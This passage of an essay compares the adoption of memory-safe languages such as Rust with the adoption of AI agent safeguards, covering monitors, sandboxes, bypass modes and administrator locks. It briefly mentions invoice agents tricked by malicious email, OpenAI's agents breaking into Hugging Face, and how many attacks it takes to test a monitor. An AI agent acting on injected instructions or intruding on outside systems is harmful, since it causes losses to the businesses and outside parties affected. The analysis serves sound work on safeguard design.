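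Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year for the rewrite. If each cost $300,000, the work would have cost about $1.70 per line, still far below the industry estimate. But Bun was an unusually favourable case. Its tests were in a third language, so the team could run more than a million checks on the new version without translating them. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his account is also an advertisement for the company's product.

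*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a harder case, in which Intel deliberately translated a program without using its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned 112,000 lines of C into safe Rust for around $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions and other named items. The result compiled, but several of its commands crashed. Another $6.50 of computing and eight hours of people's time got the official benchmark script running and one command producing exactly the right output. On a separate set of 80 small projects, with tests to guide the translation, the better of two models completed 75.

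A translation that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and old projects often lack the tests to reveal it. Wallach thinks producing evidence that the two versions behave alike is even harder than translating the code. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that no automated method it examined consistently matched human translations, and that newer methods often introduced faults such as crashes and slowdowns. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of vulnerability survived translation. The best model they tested was GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

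Rewriting old software can also introduce new mistakes. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced its basic file commands with Rust versions, and an audit of the new code found 113 issues. Botmonster Tech reports that none was a memory-safety flaw, but that the developers had made new logical mistakes in handling file paths and permissions. People had had decades to find and fix such mistakes in the old commands.

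### Five comparisons with agent safeguards

Developers who adopt memory-safe languages or agent safeguards accept some drawbacks now in return for fewer accidents later. The differences between the two suggest that developers will adopt some safeguards faster and others more slowly.

| | Memory-safe languages | Agent safeguards | What the history predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly users, though the vendor pays for fixes | Often the company that uses the agent | Faster among business customers |
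| Whether old systems must change | Not if only new code uses the language | Little for a monitor, much for data labels | Faster for monitors, slower for dual-model designs |
| Whether anyone can check the guarantee | The compiler checks most of it | Fixed rules are checkable, but monitors need attack tests | Slower for monitors |
| Whether the safe option speeds up work | Yes, on Android | Only if it replaces approvals | Faster for sandboxes and monitors that save approvals, slower for designs that block tasks |
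| How fast the product changes | Over years or decades | Over months | Faster, but easier to reverse |

**Who bears the harm.** When spyware exploits a memory flaw in a phone, the harm falls on the phone's owner, who may never find out. When an invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company that runs the agent loses the money and will probably notice within weeks. That company has a larger s in the adoption rule than a phone maker does, so it should be quicker to demand protection. This incentive doesn't help when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

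Agents have little old code of their own, and a builder can put a monitor or sandbox around an existing agent. A dual-model design is harder to add because someone has to label each tool's data. Google's method of protecting only new code also works poorly for agents. It relies on old C++ getting safer as people fix its flaws, but an old mail tool doesn't get safer with age because a fraudster can write a new malicious email every day.

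**Checking.** A programmer can add one line to a Rust file that makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` code in it. Intel used this line throughout its translation. A sandbox's list of permitted websites or a payment limit is almost as easy to check. A monitor is harder, because to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a tester must run about 300 attacks without a miss, and the result applies only to attacks of that kind. Simple checks can also mislead. Okhravi and colleagues saw one team produce a safe function that looked good in an evaluation, but the program ran an unsafe copy of it.

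Rust saved Android's engineers time whenever it helped them avoid a rollback. A monitor likewise saves Claude Code's users time if it means they have fewer actions to approve. But a stricter safeguard may stop the agent from doing the job at all, as CaMeL did with half its tasks. Rust rarely has this problem because programmers can use an `unsafe` block for the few operations that safe Rust doesn't allow.

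Restrictions can still have little downside when the job is narrow. Intel's translation model couldn't run programs or choose which code to work on. Ordinary software picked each piece of code, compiled the model's answer and prompted it again if compilation failed. The model's code never failed to compile more than four times in a row, so these limits evidently didn't prevent it from doing useful work.

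Android needed about six years to bring memory-safety flaws below 20% of its vulnerabilities, while Anthropic took about three months to extend its new default in Claude Code from individual and team plans to every plan. But agent builders replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that helped one model can hinder the next. AgentSys, for instance, raised task completion with GPT-4o and lowered it with GPT-5.1. Builders therefore have to decide repeatedly whether a safeguard is still worth keeping.

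### A setting that takes a moment to change

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a team usually chooses a language once per component, whereas a user can switch off an agent's safeguards in a moment. Rust still protects a component when its engineers are tired or late, because removing the protection would take a rewrite. An agent's safeguard lasts only if users leave it on even when it frustrates them. If 1% of its remaining users switched it off each working day and never switched it back on, only about 37% would still have it after 100 working days. In that case, we could learn very little from Android's record about whether users keep a protection, though it would still show how developers choose one.

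Cheaper translation between programming languages weakens this contrast a little. Sumner writes that until very recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. But spending 11 days and $165,000 on a translation is still a much more deliberate choice than changing a setting.

The contrast is also incomplete, because Rust programmers can opt out of some safety checks. They can mark a block of code `unsafe` at any time, yet only about 4% of the Rust code in Android, and about the same share in Bun, is inside such blocks. The exception applies only to the marked code, and reviewers can easily find it. An agent's bypass mode covers a whole session, often with nobody else watching. Agent builders could copy Rust's approach by letting users exempt a single command or website and showing the exemption to a colleague.

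Administrators can lock the defaults, which answers the objection more directly. CISA and the FBI similarly recommend that software makers let administrators require everyone in an organisation to use a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Some agent products already have comparable controls, such as GitHub's option to enforce sandboxes for Copilot.

A lock gives the decision to someone with more to lose. Suppose a sandbox wastes ten minutes of an employee's day, worth $6, and removes a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $50,000 loss that day. The employer saves $10 in expected losses and should keep the sandbox on. The employee would switch it off if they could, because they bear the annoyance and none of the loss.

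This works only where an administrator has different interests from the user. A freelancer can unlock their own settings, and an employee may move the work to a personal account if the rules are too strict. AI companies' research agents are a harder case because the managers who could lock the safeguards are also accountable for falling behind a rival.
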